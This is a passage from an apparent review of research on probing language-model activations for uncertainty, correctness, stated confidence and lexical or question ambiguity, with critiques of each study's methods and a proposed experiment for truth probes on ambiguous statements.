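To fix this, they weakened a copy of the model so that it made mistakes on easy questions, either by randomly switching off parts of the network (dropout) or by training the copy to do worse on selected questions (unlearning). Probes trained on the weakened copy were better calibrated on hard questions when applied to the original model. This suggests that artificial and real uncertainty look somewhat alike in the activations. But giving every question a lower score would also reduce the calibration error on questions the model often gets wrong, so the improvement alone doesn't prove that the probes recognised uncertainty.

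A probe score near 0.5 is better evidence that the model is uncertain if the probe is calibrated on statements of the same kind and gives confident, correct scores to some of them. Repeatedly sampling the model's answers provides a separate check. If the model places Dharān in Nepal in all 50 samples, a probe that gives a score of 0.5 has failed to detect something the model has learned. An even split between Nepal and India would be consistent with the probe's score.

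### Probes trained on right and wrong answers

Correctness probes often work at least as well as the model's own output probabilities, but how much they add varies. Dakhmouche and colleagues tested four instruction-tuned models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. Their method predicts each layer's activations from those of the layer before, using one set of regressions for questions the model answered correctly and another for questions it got wrong. For a new question, it checks which set fits better at each point in the network. A final regression combines these comparisons into one score.

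For Qwen3-8B, this method had an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.65 for the probability of the chosen option. The improvement was 0.03 for SmolLM3-3B and less than 0.01 for the Llama and Ministral models. A simpler probe on the activations themselves did almost exactly as well, so the layer-by-layer regressions added little.

Dakhmouche and colleagues also used a simple probe on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended trivia questions. Its AUROC was 0.87 to 0.90, compared with 0.74 to 0.83 for P(True) and 0.79 to 0.84 for semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning. The comparison favours the probe somewhat, because only the probe was trained on labelled answers.

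Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025), in *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, trained a separate linear probe on each of 16 datasets, covering trivia, science, common sense, arithmetic and programming, to predict whether the model's own answer matched the answer key. For Llama-3.1-8B, probe accuracy at the best layer ranged from 58% on a set of school maths problems to 76% on some of the factual datasets. They treat 50% as chance accuracy, which is right only if correct and incorrect answers are equally common.

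The directions for different datasets were often nearly perpendicular, and most probes did little better than chance on other datasets. The main exceptions were the three sets of maths problems, where a probe trained on one often worked on the others. Cohen and colleagues conclude that models encode several types of uncertainty.

Their results are also compatible with a shared signal that probes trained on a single dataset fail to isolate. Cho and colleagues trained probes on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and tested them on three other datasets. The average AUROC was between 0.39 and 0.66, depending on the model. When they trained on several datasets together and tested on one they had left out, the average rose to between 0.73 and 0.91 in the five models with at least a billion parameters. In the smaller GPT-2 models, joint training barely helped.

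The datasets also differ in what makes a model fail. A wrong answer to a maths problem may come from a calculation error, and a wrong answer to a trivia question from a missing fact. Cohen and colleagues have good evidence that different errors need different probes, but much less evidence that each probe detects a distinct type of uncertainty.

Simple wording cues probably don't explain the success of such probes. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), a model answered 7,227 TriviaQA questions, checked each answer and could then change it. A classifier using only word frequencies and lengths predicted whether the model endorsed its first answer with an AUROC of 0.56, and whether its second answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.59. However, the classifier had only 100 word features for the questions and 100 for the answers, too few to cover most names, so a probe could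 still rely on how familiar the names are.

### Wrong answers that are not uncertain

A model can be confident in a false answer. On TruthfulQA, Cho and colleagues' probes separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.97 in 11 models. In the four models for which they list output-based measures, P(True), semantic entropy and the spread of the token probabilities reached only 0.44 to 0.64. If the models had been uncertain about their incorrect answers, these measures should have separated them from the correct ones better.

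On three more ordinary datasets, P(True) scored 0.93 to 0.95 in Qwen2-7B, about the same as the probe-like score based on average activations (0.91 to 0.97). Reading activations therefore outperformed P(True) mainly on misconceptions, which models often repeat with high probability.

The TruthfulQA probes are unlikely to depend on simple cues, such as how misconceptions are usually worded. A probe using length alone had an AUROC of 0.54, and the ordinary probe still reached 0.93 on new paraphrases of the answers. Cho and colleagues also steered Qwen2-7B-Instruct along the probe's direction while it answered questions. Its error rate was 0.61 with the strongest negative steering and 0.52 with the strongest positive steering, while random directions changed it by less than a percentage point. The direction therefore has some influence on whether answers are correct, although most errors remained.

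Misleading text can also produce confident errors. Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, gave three models questions with no passage, a correct passage, or one that an AI model had rewritten to contain false information. They sampled 15 answers to each question. The models usually answered some questions correctly without a passage but usually got them wrong with a misleading one. On these questions, an uncertainty measure based on candidate tokens' scores stayed low. The measure covers only the most confident tokens in each response, so it may miss uncertainty elsewhere. Still, a probe trained on these errors would partly learn to detect that a model had been misled.

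*Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence* (2026) trains probes to distinguish wrong answers from right ones, using only answers that the model marked as confident. Because stated confidence is the same in both groups, it can't explain a probe's success. The activations for right and wrong answers begin to separate in the middle layers. Comparing confident and hesitant answers that are all correct would help separate uncertainty from error.

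### Stated confidence and accuracy

Models often state confidence levels that have little to do with their accuracy. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for the reason in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. They used one prompt that asked only for an answer and another that asked only for the model's confidence that it could answer correctly.

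For each question, the accuracy probe predicted the share of 50 sampled answers that were correct. This share is closer to a measure of uncertainty than a single right-or-wrong label, because it distinguishes a question the model gets right half the time from one it always gets wrong. In Qwen2.5-7B, the position of an activation along the probe's direction correlated with this share at 0.80. A second probe predicted the model's stated confidence, and the cosine between the two probes' directions was below 0.04 at every layer.

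Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has well-calibrated information about its own accuracy but doesn't use it when stating its confidence. A low cosine between the two probes' directions is weak evidence for this, particularly because the probes use activations from different prompts, and changing the prompt can rotate a direction. Miao and Ungar made a stronger comparison by finding ten directions for each quantity. The average angle between the two sets was 76 to 80 degrees, depending on the layer, compared with 79 degrees for random sets. So the near-perpendicular result doesn't depend on one pair of weight vectors.

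However, the relationship changed with the prompt. The cosine between the difference-in-means directions for confidence and accuracy, computed within each prompt, rose to 0.26 when the model only had to rate its confidence and fell as low as −0.63 when it also had to solve the problem.

Miao and Ungar attribute this reversal to interference from reasoning. But in their combined prompt for maths problems, they ask for the rating before the solution, and they read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model has written either. The reversal must therefore come from the instruction to do both tasks or from processing within the prompt, not from written reasoning.

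Steering along the stated-confidence direction changes the ratings. On maths problems, Llama's average rating was 45 out of 100 without steering, 86 with the strongest positive steering and 18 with the strongest negative steering. Miao and Ungar then used the accuracy probe to choose how strongly to steer on each question, which greatly reduced the calibration error on these problems.

| Model | ECE of stated confidence | ECE after steering |
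|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.149 | 0.037 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.351 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.360 | 0.107 |

The activations therefore contain enough information to correct the ratings. But the steered rating is in effect the accuracy probe's prediction put into words, so its good calibration isn't evidence that the model would use this information without steering.

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) examines when models form a confidence rating. Steering at the token immediately after the answer changed the confidence the model stated later, but steering at the next token or at the first token of the answer did not. This suggests that a model forms much of its rating soon after answering and retrieves it when asked.

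### Stated confidence and the decision to commit

A model's stated confidence may be a better predictor of whether it will stand by an answer than of whether the answer is correct. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had eight models answer questions and rate their confidence. Later, each model saw its answer again and chose whether to pass it on to a user or reply "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted correctness, by an average of 0.16 in AUROC. For calibrated token probabilities, the difference was indistinguishable from zero.

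Such a difference could arise even if stated confidence were purely an estimate of correctness. Suppose a model withholds every answer it rates below 60%. The rating then perfectly predicts whether the model answers, with an AUROC of 1, but it predicts correctness only as well as the model's information allows.

For the four models tested without step-by-step reasoning, Kumaran tried to rule this out by removing the part of stated confidence that the token probabilities could predict. The remainder still predicted the choice (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). Kumaran argues that if ratings were only noisy estimates of correctness, the remainder would be noise and predict neither. This holds only if the noise affects the rating but not the choice. If a random error lowers a model's rating and therefore makes it withhold the answer, the remainder will predict the choice but not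 correctness. The result does show that stated confidence shares something with the later choice that has little connection to correctness.

Activations showed the same pattern. Kumaran trained probes on Gemma 4 31B's activations at the token right after the answer, before the model had seen any mention of withholding it.

| Position of the probe | AUROC for the later choice | AUROC for correctness |
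|---|---|---|
| Last token of the question | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Right after the answer | 0.94 | 0.66 |

The directions of the two probes after the answer were nearly orthogonal (cosine −0.01). Some of the difference in AUROC is expected because the choice is the model's own behaviour, while correctness also depends on facts the model may not have. The correctness probe did about as well as the token probabilities and stated ratings combined, so it added little information about the facts. The choice probe's AUROC was about 0.12 higher than that of the same combination.

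Kumaran also computed one direction for high versus low stated confidence and another for high versus low token probability. The cosine similarity between them was 0.35 to 0.48 in the relevant layers of Gemma 4 and about 0.80 in one layer of Gemma 3, so different measures of confidence can have quite similar directions in some models. In Gemma 4, pushing activations along the part of the stated-confidence direction perpendicular to the token-probability direction made the model withhold more answers. The part specific to token probability also affected whether the model answered, so neither quantity alone accounts for that choice.

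### Confidence during a conversation

A user's reply can move these measures in opposite directions. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) compared four of them on the same conversations: stated confidence, token probability, P(True) and a correctness probe trained only on the model's first answers. In one test, Qwen2.5-7B answered 200 trivia questions, and the user then called each answer wrong and proposed a plausible but incorrect alternative. The model's accuracy fell from 0.59 to 0.44 on the 195 questions with usable ratings.

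| Measure | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Token probability | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Correctness probe | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| P(True) | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

Calibration improved when measured by stated confidence but worsened when measured by token probability. The improvement is also less impressive than it looks, because average stated confidence fell from 0.28 to 0.10 and remained about 0.3 below the model's accuracy.

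In another test, the user only asked the model to answer again. Qwen2.5-7B answered 81 questions wrongly both times, yet the probe's score rose by 0.32 on average, even on questions held out of the probe's training. A measure of correctness should not rise when the new answer is also wrong. Tran concludes that the probe tracks how persistently the model keeps an answer rather than whether the answer is true.

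Probes trained on randomly shuffled labels showed almost no rise, so a general shift in the activations cannot explain the rise on its own. But besides Qwen2.5-7B, only Llama-3-8B showed the same result, with a rise of 0.12 to 0.20. In four other models, the rise was small, inconsistent or negative on new questions. The disagreement between the measures was more widespread than the evidence for this explanation of the probe's behaviour. Whether or not the explanation holds, a correctness probe trained on first answers may not be reliable later in a conversation.

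### How these studies treat ambiguous questions

None of the main studies labels ambiguous questions separately, and they differ in whether they treat a wrong answer as a sign of uncertainty.

| Study | Are ambiguous questions separate? | Does "incorrect" stand in for "uncertain"? |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | No. Some datasets contain real search queries, which can be ambiguous. | Yes. They call the direction that predicts wrong answers an uncertainty direction. |
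| Dakhmouche and colleagues | No, but they use multiple-choice questions to reduce ambiguity. TriviaQA lacks this safeguard. | Yes. |
| Cho and colleagues | No. | No. They use "confidence" to mean an internal representation of correctness. |
| Miao and Ungar | No. | Partly. They use the share of correct answers over repeated attempts. |
| Kumaran | No, though most of the tests are multiple-choice. | No. The study measures correctness, confidence and the later choice separately. |
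| Tran | No. | No. The study compares several measures with correctness. |

Hager and colleagues do distinguish the two sources of uncertainty when they induce it in a model. They note that ambiguous or unanswerable questions would also make a model fail, but that the resulting uncertainty would be aleatoric, so they weakened the model instead in their main experiments.

Ambiguity can distort a correctness label even when the model has all the relevant facts. Suppose a model answers "How many people live in Georgia?" with 3.7 million, which is about right for the country. If the answer key gives 11 million, for the US state, the researchers mark the answer wrong. They then train the probe on a well-informed answer as an example of uncertainty.

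Sampling many answers doesn't solve this problem. If a model is asked for Georgia's population and gives the country's 25 times and the state's 25 times, its measured accuracy is 0.5. Its accuracy would also be 0.5 if it always answered about the intended Georgia but gave a wrong figure half the time. A probe trained to predict this accuracy would have the same target in both cases. Multiple-choice options can remove the ambiguity if they include the population of only one Georgia.

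## Words and sentences with more than one meaning

Most studies of uncertainty don't label ambiguous examples, so evidence about ambiguity has to come from experiments that use ambiguous material on purpose. Many of these experiments use an ambiguous word whose meaning is clear from the rest of the sentence, while fewer use sentences that remain ambiguous as a whole.

### Kinds of ambiguity

| Kind | Example | Readings |
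|---|---|---|
| Lexical | She is looking for a match. | She wants to light something, or she wants a partner. |
| Syntactic | The man saw the woman with the telescope. | He looked through the telescope, or she had it with her. |
| Scope | The novel has not been banned in many schools. | Many schools have not banned it, or it is not the case that many schools have. |
| None (general word) | Maria bought an animal. | There is one reading, which covers dogs, cats and so on. |

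The scope example comes from AmbiEnt, a dataset of premise–hypothesis pairs that Liu and colleagues published in 2023. In a sample of its ambiguous pairs, 20% involved lexical ambiguity, 9% syntactic ambiguity and 8% scope. The largest group, 45%, was pragmatic, meaning the ambiguity lies in what the speaker is using the words to do. For example, "I'm afraid the cat was hit by a car" can express a worry or break bad news.

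A general word such as "animal" applies to many kinds of thing but has one meaning. Linguists distinguish it from an ambiguous word such as "bank" by testing for crossed readings, in which the word refers to a different kind of thing for each subject. "Anna went to the bank and so did Ben" can't normally mean that Anna went to a river and Ben to a cash machine. But "Anna bought an animal and so did Ben" can describe Anna buying a dog and Ben a cat.

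The test works less well on harder cases. *I don't believe in word senses* argues that people may accept a crossed reading in one test sentence and reject it in another, and that a sentence where it sounds plausible can be found with more effort. Most experiments therefore use clear cases.

### Encoding the readings and encoding the ambiguity

A model encodes a reading if its activations depend on which meaning applies. For example, the activation at "bank" may differ between a sentence about a flood and one about a loan. A model encodes ambiguity if its activations show a common pattern for sentences with several readings, such as those about the match, the telescope and Georgia, and not for unambiguous sentences.

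A model could encode one meaning of an ambiguous word without encoding the others. If it took "Georgia" to mean the US state in every sentence, for example, it might encode that meaning perfectly and not encode the country at all.

Traces of two readings do not show ambiguity either. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) uses probes to predict how a model parses garden-path sentences, which readers tend to misparse at first ("After the guests ate the cake was gone"). For versions with only one possible parse, the probes mostly gave the correct parse a higher probability, but they usually gave the other parse some probability too.

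### Two meanings of one word

Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, compared activations for the same word in two sentences that give it different meanings, such as "The bank of the river was muddy" and "I need to go to the bank to deposit money". They used 156 to 167 such pairs per model, and 86 to 94 pairs for words like "mouse", whose newer meaning grew out of an older one. Results were similar for the two groups.

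At each layer, they measured the cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity) between the word's two activations. This table gives the average distances for words with unrelated meanings (means for GPT-2, medians for the others).

| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 |

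The activations differ most in the middle layers and then become more alike again. The models' predictions, however, keep diverging. To measure this, Scott and colleagues took the model's last step, which turns an activation into probabilities for the next token, and applied it at every layer. They compared the two resulting sets of probabilities, P and Q, with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ Pᵢ log(Pᵢ / Qᵢ)

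This is 0 if the two sets are identical, and it grows when Q gives a low probability to tokens that P makes likely. In GPT-2, it averaged 2.1 in early layers, 10.7 in middle layers and 16.5 in late layers. It was also highest in the late layers of the other two models. Two activations can therefore point in fairly similar directions and still lead to very different predictions.

In a patching test, Scott and colleagues copied the word's activation from one sentence into the other and measured what share of the ten most likely next tokens then matched those of the source sentence. In Qwen, the share was about 0.24 for early layers, 0.68 for middle layers and 0.95 for late layers. They conclude that the late activations, although they look more alike, still determine the output.

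The late-layer figure is close to guaranteed, because a model computes its prediction at each position from the final layer's activation there. Replacing that activation replaces the prediction, whether or not the word is ambiguous. The middle-layer figure is more informative, because many later layers could still have restored the original meaning from the rest of the sentence.

Some of the example sentences are also a poor fit for the method. One patching pair is "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing". In these models, the activation at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the activation at "bank" is the same in both sentences and swapping it can't change anything. Patching can only have an effect at a later token, where the activations would differ even if "bank" had one meaning. Likewise, the activation at "bank" in "The bank of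 the river was muddy" can't reflect the word "river", which comes later.

A control experiment in Llama measured the distance for an ordinary word when its sentence was reordered, such as "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". The median distance in the middle layers was 0.22, against 0.55 for the ambiguous words. Word order therefore can't fully explain the larger distance, but the bank sentences, unlike the reordered ones, also differ in the words they contain, which could explain some of it. A stricter control would put a word with one meaning, such as "spoon", into two unrelated sentences.

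Scott and colleagues didn't train a probe, and they note that their measures don't show whether a linear probe could recover the meaning at each layer. They also meant each sentence to have only one sensible reading, so the experiment tests how models encode readings, not whether they encode ambiguity.

### Invented ambiguous and general words

Real ambiguous words differ from real general words in many ways, including how common they are. In *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts*, Regneri, Scheller and Laue (2026) avoided part of this problem by inventing both kinds of word. They chose two words from a collection of texts, made up a third that resembles both, and replaced the originals with it.

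- For an ambiguous pseudoword, they chose words with very different meanings. "Structure" and "marmalade" became "structalade".
- For a general pseudoword, they chose words with very similar meanings and checked by hand that both belong to one category. "Mango" and "papaya" became "papango".

They measured similarity by the cosine between word vectors, which was −0.16 for the first pair and 0.90 for the second. They call the general words underspecified. Such a word can leave another statement underdetermined. For example, if we know only that Maria bought a papango, we can't tell whether she bought a mango.

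Regneri and colleagues then trained small six-layer models from scratch on recipes or simple children's stories containing 1 to 50 pseudowords. In some versions they replaced every occurrence of the original words, and in others only half of them.

| Measure | Ambiguous pseudowords | General pseudowords |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy at predicting the next token, full replacement | Rises | Rises |
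| The same, half replacement | No significant change | No significant change |
| Accuracy on batches of text with pseudowords, compared with other batches | Lower | Higher, but only significantly so with full replacement |
| Entropy of the model's weights | Rises for recipes only | Rises for recipes only |
| Shift towards a meaning that the sentence names | Clear in the middle layers | Almost none |

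We can learn little about ambiguity from the overall rise in accuracy. Regneri and colleagues attribute the rise to the smaller vocabulary, and it closely followed the fall in the ratio of distinct tokens to all tokens. The reason may be even simpler: the models split each pseudoword into several tokens, and once the first one or two have appeared, the rest are easy to predict.

The entropy in the table measures how evenly a weight matrix spreads its effect over independent directions, not how unsure a model is about a sentence. Regneri and colleagues expected it to rise with ambiguity, and it did, mostly in the middle layers. But it also rose for general words, so it doesn't separate ambiguous words from general ones.

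The last row comes from comparing activations at the end of short sentences. A neutral sentence is "This is another structalade, like the other one", and a disambiguated version ends in "like the other marmalade". The question is whether this ending moves the activation towards that of "This is another marmalade, like the other one". Let x₀ be the activation for the neutral pseudoword sentence, x₁ and x₂ those for the versions that name each original word, and y₁ and y₂ those for the neutral sentences about the original words. Then

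shift = ½ [cos(x₁, y₁) − cos(x₀, y₁) + cos(x₂, y₂) − cos(x₀, y₂)]

If naming marmalade raised the first similarity from 0.80 to 0.90, and naming structure raised the second from 0.60 to 0.80, the shift would be 0.15.

Regneri and colleagues conclude that models resolve ambiguous words but don't make general words more specific. This would be sensible, since a cook can often follow a recipe without knowing which fruit it means. But the measure favours this result. As they acknowledge, "papango" may already be so close to both "mango" and "papaya" that it has little room to shift. The disambiguated sentence also shares the word "marmalade" with the sentence it is compared to, which could by itself raise the similarity.

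The meanings of the ambiguous pseudowords also differed in frequency. In the original recipes, "marmalade" occurs 6,673 times and "structure" 334 times, so "structalade", which replaces both, means marmalade in about 95% of its occurrences. In neutral sentences, the activations for ambiguous pseudowords leaned towards the more frequent meaning. A model may therefore treat an ambiguous word without context largely as if it had its usual meaning, which would make the ambiguity hard for a probe to find.

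### Asking models about ambiguous sentences

The first broad tests on sentences used the AmbiEnt dataset. Liu and colleagues gave models an ambiguous sentence and one of its readings, then asked whether each of four claims was true: that the sentence may mean this, does not necessarily mean this, cannot mean this, and can only mean this. GPT-4, the best model in 2023, was right 63.0% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. It judged all four claims correctly for only 2.5% of readings, below the 6.25% expected from random guessing. For 76% of pairs of readings, it contradicted itself by accepting that the sentence may mean either one, that it can only mean the first, and that it can only mean the second.

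GPT-4 did no better when it had to write out the readings itself. Crowdworkers judged its attempts correct for 32% of sentences, compared with about 90% for the readings in the dataset.

Liu and colleagues also ran a test that didn't ask about ambiguity. They had a model continue each clear version of an ambiguous sentence, then measured how much less likely those continuations were after the ambiguous sentence itself. They did the same with a distractor, made by replacing one noun. If a model allows for every reading, the distractor's continuations should drop the most in likelihood. With FLAN-T5, this happened for 81.0% of sentences, compared with 32.8% by chance, although the model got only 56.4% of the true-or-false claims right.

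FLAN-T5's predictions may therefore have allowed for readings that it could not identify when asked. But replacing "school" with "library" also changes the topic, which the clear versions keep, so the model could pass part of this test using the topic alone.

More recent models do fairly well when someone names a reading or tells them that the text is ambiguous. In a 2026 competition, systems read a short story containing an ambiguous word and rated how plausible one meaning was, from 1 to 5. The scoring compared each rating with the average of five people's ratings (*SwanNLP at SemEval-2026 Task 5*, 2026). *NCL-UoR at SemEval-2026 Task 5* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's ratings had a correlation of 0.73 with these averages.

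*Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) tests whether models can find ambiguities planted in business tasks. Of the types of ambiguity each model named, 88% were correct for GPT-5.1 and 92% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. But the prompt listed possible types and required the models to name exactly three for every task, so the results don't show whether they would notice an ambiguity unprompted or recognise that a task has none.

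Models seem to be worse at recognising whether a sentence is ambiguous. In *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026), the best model was Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, ahead of newer Qwen3 models, and many models were heavily biased towards one answer, such as "Yes". *Correct-Detect* (Shore, Scheinberg and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B on pronouns, as in "Matthew told Joshua that the client bored him". With suitable prompts, the models could pick the right person in clear sentences or detect the ambiguous ones, but not both at once. These models are all at least a year old, so current ones may do better.

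### Probes compared with prompts

A model's activations may contain information that its answers miss, so several researchers have trained probes to detect ambiguity. Such probes can easily mislead. An early study, *Sentence Ambiguity, Grammaticality and Complexity Probes* (Bhattacharya, Zouhar and Bojar, 2022), used 461 image captions with ambiguous verbs and 461 random captions. Probes on the activations of BERT, an older language model, were consistently more than 50% accurate, but a classifier that used only weighted word counts did about as well. In one comparison, the probe was 58% accurate and the word-count classifier 66%. Words such as "man" and "woman" were among the strongest signs of an unambiguous caption.

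Karamolegkou, Eberle and colleagues (2025) tried to control the wording more tightly in *Trick or Neat*. They made 1,529 items from 40 sentences or sentence pairs with lexical, syntactic or sound-based ambiguity by changing a word or the word order. In the telescope sentence, changing "telescope" to "binoculars" keeps the ambiguity, but changing it to "dress" leaves only one sensible reading, because people don't use dresses to see things.

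They first asked four models of roughly 7 billion parameters whether each sentence was ambiguous, using eight prompts. On the syntactic sentences, about half of which were ambiguous, average accuracy was between 36% and 53%. On the premises from AmbiEnt, Qwen-2.5 and Mistral reached about 70%. But Gemma called nearly everything ambiguous and scored only 30% there, which suggests that always answering "not ambiguous" would also score about 70%.

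Linear probes did much better. For Llama-3 and Gemma, Karamolegkou and colleagues trained them on activations at different tokens of the sentence.

| Token | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| First noun and first verb | 60–70% |
| Last noun and final full stop | 90% or more, from layer 5 |
| End of the prompt | 85–90%, from layer 12 |

Karamolegkou and colleagues conclude that the models contain information about ambiguity that they don't use in their answers. But the probing data had only 142 sentences, all variants of the one about the telescope, and the replaced word often determines the label. A probe could therefore score highly by separating things people can look through, such as telescopes and binoculars, from things they can't, such as dresses and books. This would also explain why accuracy is highest from the last noun onwards, since that is often where the telescope appears.

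The comparison with prompting is uneven too, because the probes learned from labelled variants of the same sentence, while the models received no examples. A better test would train the probe on the telescope sentences and apply it to another kind of ambiguity, such as "She fed her cat food". A probe that had only learned to detect a category of objects would be unlikely to succeed there. *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* (2025) does test probes across datasets, but on ambiguous questions, which are neither true nor false.

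### Vague words

A vague word such as "warm" has borderline cases rather than a set of separate readings. In *Finding Fuzziness in Neural Network Models of Language Processing*, Misra and Rayz (2021) looked for this gradual boundary in the outputs of RoBERTa, which they used for natural language inference. The premise gave a temperature, and the hypothesis described it with a vague word. The scores below are the model's probabilities for "entailment".

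| Premise | Cold | Cool | Warm | Hot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is 0 degrees in the bedroom. | 0.961 | 0.962 | 0.009 | 0.004 |
| It is 70 degrees in the living room. | 0.002 | 0.928 | 0.902 | 0.713 |

At 70 degrees, the model accepted "cool" and "warm" together, which fits a borderline case. Across the temperature range, the scores for "hot" were close to the square of those for "warm". In a classic fuzzy logic proposal, "very" squares a degree of truth, so "hot" behaved like "very warm".

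However, the scores are probabilities of a label, so they could reflect the model's uncertainty about what to answer. The second premise also gives no unit, and 70 degrees is mild in Fahrenheit but extremely hot in Celsius. Misra and Rayz studied outputs, so their results don't show whether vague sentences have different activations from ambiguous or uncertain ones.

### A truth probe for ambiguous statements

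No published study appears to have tested truth probes on ambiguous declarative sentences as a separate class, so we don't know what a truth probe outputs when one reading of a sentence is true and another is false.

A simple experiment could find out. It needs an ambiguous sentence and a clear version of each reading:

- Ambiguous: "Georgia has more inhabitants than Norway."
- True reading: "The US state of Georgia has more inhabitants than Norway."
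- False reading: "The country of Georgia has more inhabitants than Norway."

The same truth probe scores all three. If A, T and F are the scores of the ambiguous sentence, the true reading and the false reading, the position of the ambiguous sentence between the other two is

r = (A − F) / (T − F)

With scores of 1, 2 and −2, r would be 3/4 = 0.75. Researchers should first check that T is high and F is low, because otherwise the model may not have learned the populations.

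If r is near 0 or 1 for most sentences, the model usually settles on one reading. If r is near 0.5 for most sentences, the model may be combining the readings, or its activations may lie somewhere the probe can't interpret.

Three more sentences would help interpret the result. "Georgia has fewer inhabitants than Norway" is false of the state and true of the country. If a model always represents "Georgia" as the state, r should be near 1 for the original sentence and near 0 for this one. "Georgia has fewer inhabitants than China" is true on both readings, so if it scores lower than its two clear versions, something other than truth is affecting the probe. The clear versions are also longer than the original. Comparing the original with "The place called Georgia has more inhabitants than Norway", which is longer but still ambiguous, would show whether added words change the score.

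The middle layers are a better starting point than the early ones, because Poulis and colleagues found that truth probes in early layers fail on negated sentences. Each sentence also needs its own prompt, with the same surrounding text in every prompt, since Schouten and colleagues showed that even irrelevant text before a statement can change its score.

The experiment should include uncertain statements, such as the one about Dharān, because they may also score near the middle. Researchers could then distinguish ambiguity from uncertainty by rewriting the statements. Specifying which Georgia is meant should move the score up or down, while specifying which Dharān is meant should not change it. But this method needs several sentences to identify the ambiguity. To find out whether the activations for the original sentence already mark it as ambiguous, researchers would need to train a second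 probe to tell ambiguous statements from uncertain ones, and test it on names and sentence structures it has not seen.

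## Ambiguous questions, and how to separate them from gaps in knowledge

An ambiguous question has several readings, each with its own answer rather than its own truth value. "How many people live in Georgia?" has one answer for the US state and another for the country. Ambiguous questions are easier to study than ambiguous statements because existing datasets pair each question with a clearer version.

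Probes can tell ambiguous and unambiguous versions of a question apart with over 90% accuracy, in some models from a single number in the activations. But that number probably reflects the length of the question. Comparing a model's answers before and after a clarification is a better way to separate ambiguity from missing knowledge, although it doesn't show how the activations encode either.

### Probes for ambiguous questions

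*Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) uses questions from two datasets. For AmbigQA, annotators identified questions with several plausible interpretations and rewrote each question once per interpretation. SituatedQA contains questions whose answers depend on a time or place.

| Dataset | Ambiguous version | Clear version |
|---|---|---|
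| AmbigQA | Who won MVP at the All-Star game 2018? | Who won MVP at the NBA All-Star game in 2018? |
| SituatedQA | Who was the president in 1989? | Who was the president in 1989 in Russia? |

Zhang and colleagues call both kinds of question ambiguous. The second example is closer to an underdetermined question, because "the president" has a clear meaning but the question leaves out the country.

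They tested chat versions of Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 7B, in five steps:

1. They ran each question through the model and took the activations of all its tokens at layer 14.
2. They averaged these activations over the *T* tokens, so that h̄ = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_T) / T.
3. They trained a logistic regression probe on 400 ambiguous and 400 clear questions, and tested it on 1,000 of each.
4. They ranked the dimensions of the average by the size of their weights in the probe, added random noise to the highest-ranked ones, and looked for the number of dimensions at which accuracy dropped most.
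5. They trained a new probe on those dimensions alone.

A dimension here is a fixed position in the activation vector, such as number 2070. Zhang and colleagues call the dimensions from step 4 "ambiguity-encoding neurons". They found one in Mistral, one in Gemma and three in Llama, and these were the same on both datasets. This table gives the accuracy of the two probes in per cent.

| Model | Selected dimensions | AmbigQA, all dimensions | AmbigQA, selected only | SituatedQA, all dimensions | SituatedQA, selected only |
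|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 2070 | 93 | 90 | 94 | 92 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 788, 1384, 4062 | 91 | 89 | 95 | 94 |
| Gemma 7B | 1995 | 95 | 92 | 97 | 97 |

When prompted to identify ambiguous questions, the same models were only 47% to 60% accurate. The small probes also worked well when trained on one dataset and tested on the other. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models encode ambiguity in a compact form that carries over between domains.

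### What the selected dimensions contain

A few of a language model's activations are far larger than the rest. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that at one layer of LLaMA2-7B the largest was 2,622, while the median was 0.2. These massive activations occur in the same few dimensions whatever the input. They appear at the first token and, in some models, at punctuation marks and words such as "of".

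Sun, Chen and colleagues identify dimension 2070 as massive in Mistral 7B. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) identifies dimensions 788, 1384 and 4062 as massive in Llama 3 8B. The ambiguity probes rely on exactly these dimensions. Llama 3 8B's activations have 4,096 dimensions, so three chosen at random would match the three massive ones about once in 11 billion tries.

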